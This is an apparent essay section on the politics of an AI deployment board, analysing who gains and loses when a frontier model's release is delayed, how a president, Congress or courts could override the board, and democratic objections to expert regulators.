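When a board delays a model's release, customers, software developers and investors notice within hours, and the national press reports it the same day. This happens even without a regulator. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) covered the company's own decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Most voters probably hear about the board's delay too, but few decide their vote on it.

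The company loses the most from the delay. If it expected sales of $2 billion a month and keeps half of them by selling older models, it loses $1 billion a month, or $6 billion over the six-month delay. Spending $100 million on lobbying is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of ending the delay a month early by more than ten percentage points. These figures are hypothetical, but Bove reports that Anthropic is valued at $965 billion, so a company of this kind could afford the lobbying.

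Some security specialists lose too, because they would have used the model to find flaws before attackers did. OpenAI made this argument when it had to restrict GPT-5.6. Within three days of the order against Fable 5, more than 100 cybersecurity experts were demanding that the order be reversed, according to *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026). The order took away a product people were already using, so people might react more slowly to a delay before release.

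The people who benefit are those who would otherwise have lost electricity in an attack, and nobody can identify them. NICE likewise could not identify the patients whose care would have been cut to pay for Herceptin. An accident would change this because its victims could be identified.

Several people and institutions could shorten the delay or make it pointless.

| Who | What they could do | What it would take |
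|---|---|---|
| The board | Grant the licence early | Better safeguards and a majority vote |
| The president | Replace members who support the delay | Letters of dismissal, then Senate approval of successors |
| Congress | License the model or repeal the ban | A new law, with two-thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes it |
| A court | Cancel the delay | A lawsuit showing that the board broke the law |
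| A foreign rival | Release a similar model | No American approval |

The president has the easiest route to overriding the board, and the earlier inequality shows when it would be worth taking. Most polls suggest that voters favour caution, so let *v* be −10, meaning that overriding the board is unpopular. Let organised interests offer a reward (*g*) of 5, and let the attack cost (*c*) be 2. At a salience of 0.1, the president loses 1 point with voters but gains 5 from the industry. The net gain of 4 exceeds *c*, so overriding the board is worthwhile. At a salience of 0.4, the net gain is 5 − 4 = 1, which is less than *c*. Public attention therefore protects the board once salience passes 0.3. If enough voters want the product, as they did with cancer drugs, *v* becomes positive and attention endangers the board instead.

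A six-month delay would also give opponents plenty of time. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, about a tenth as long, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). They ended in a bargain in which Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards, and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). A president might offer the delayed company similar terms and present the early release as a success for safety.

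### Whether an AI board could survive quietly

A board that rules on deployment could plausibly stay technical. It would mostly design tests, check minor updates and approve models that pass, and voters rank many other issues above AI. Companies also delay models for their own reasons, and a board that confirmed those delays would face little opposition. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed a frontier model by six weeks to improve its safeguards. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that a new law could let the federal testing centre decide when a pause in training is warranted.

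Industry support of this kind may depend on rules applying to every company. Johnson reports that Amodei did not want Anthropic to stand alone while competitors passed it. A company that supports such rules may still fight a ruling that applies only to its own model.

NICE's few refusals each year are easy to miss among its many approvals. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so each refusal would involve a famous company and a product its customers had been waiting for. An accident could suddenly make the whole subject salient, and opponents with billions of dollars at stake could make it salient without one. AI may also be becoming a bigger political issue. Johnson describes November's midterm elections as defined in part by a backlash against AI, although its role was smaller in the polls, and Democratic leaders have promised to make AI regulation a priority.

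A body that only designs tests and publishes results could probably work for years without attracting much attention. A board that can refuse to approve models would probably face a serious challenge the first time it blocked an important one, and its record on routine cases would help only if the board had made allies.

### The democratic objection

Even if low visibility would protect an AI board, some people would object to relying on it. Culpepper found that business gets its way most easily when few voters are paying attention, and a quiet AI board would deal mainly with the companies it regulated. Those companies would supply much of its information and later hire many of its staff. Decisions about who may use the most capable systems, and how much danger everyone else must accept, could affect the whole population. In a democracy, people should be able to argue about such decisions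 and remove those who make them badly, but as Tucker notes, voters can dismiss only the governors they elect.

Blinder replies that elected politicians can choose the goals in public and leave only the means to experts. He compares Congress to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would be tempted later. Under his proposal, politicians would also appoint the agency's leaders, the agency would explain its decisions, and Congress could take back the agency's power. For AI, legislators could debate and publish limits on what a released model may do in tests, and the board would apply them.

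This reply is sound but incomplete, because experts who prepare the options still have a great deal of influence. The Cato Institute (2011), a libertarian think tank, made this objection to proposals for expert bodies that a legislature could overrule, arguing that whoever sets the agenda usually wins. The public could also lose control if politicians override the experts in private. Tucker proposes writing any power of override into the statute and requiring politicians to use it openly. The law could let a president license a model that the board had refused, but only by publishing a signed order with reasons. A president who can dismiss the board's members already has most of this power, so the rule would add little to it, and voters would know whom to blame if the model caused harm.

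Congress could also use Blinder's single vote to approve or reject a whole set of AI limits at once, which would make it harder to add an exemption for one company. The method would probably work less well than it did for military bases, because each list of closures spared most districts. A set of AI limits would affect every leading developer, so they would all have a reason to oppose it together.
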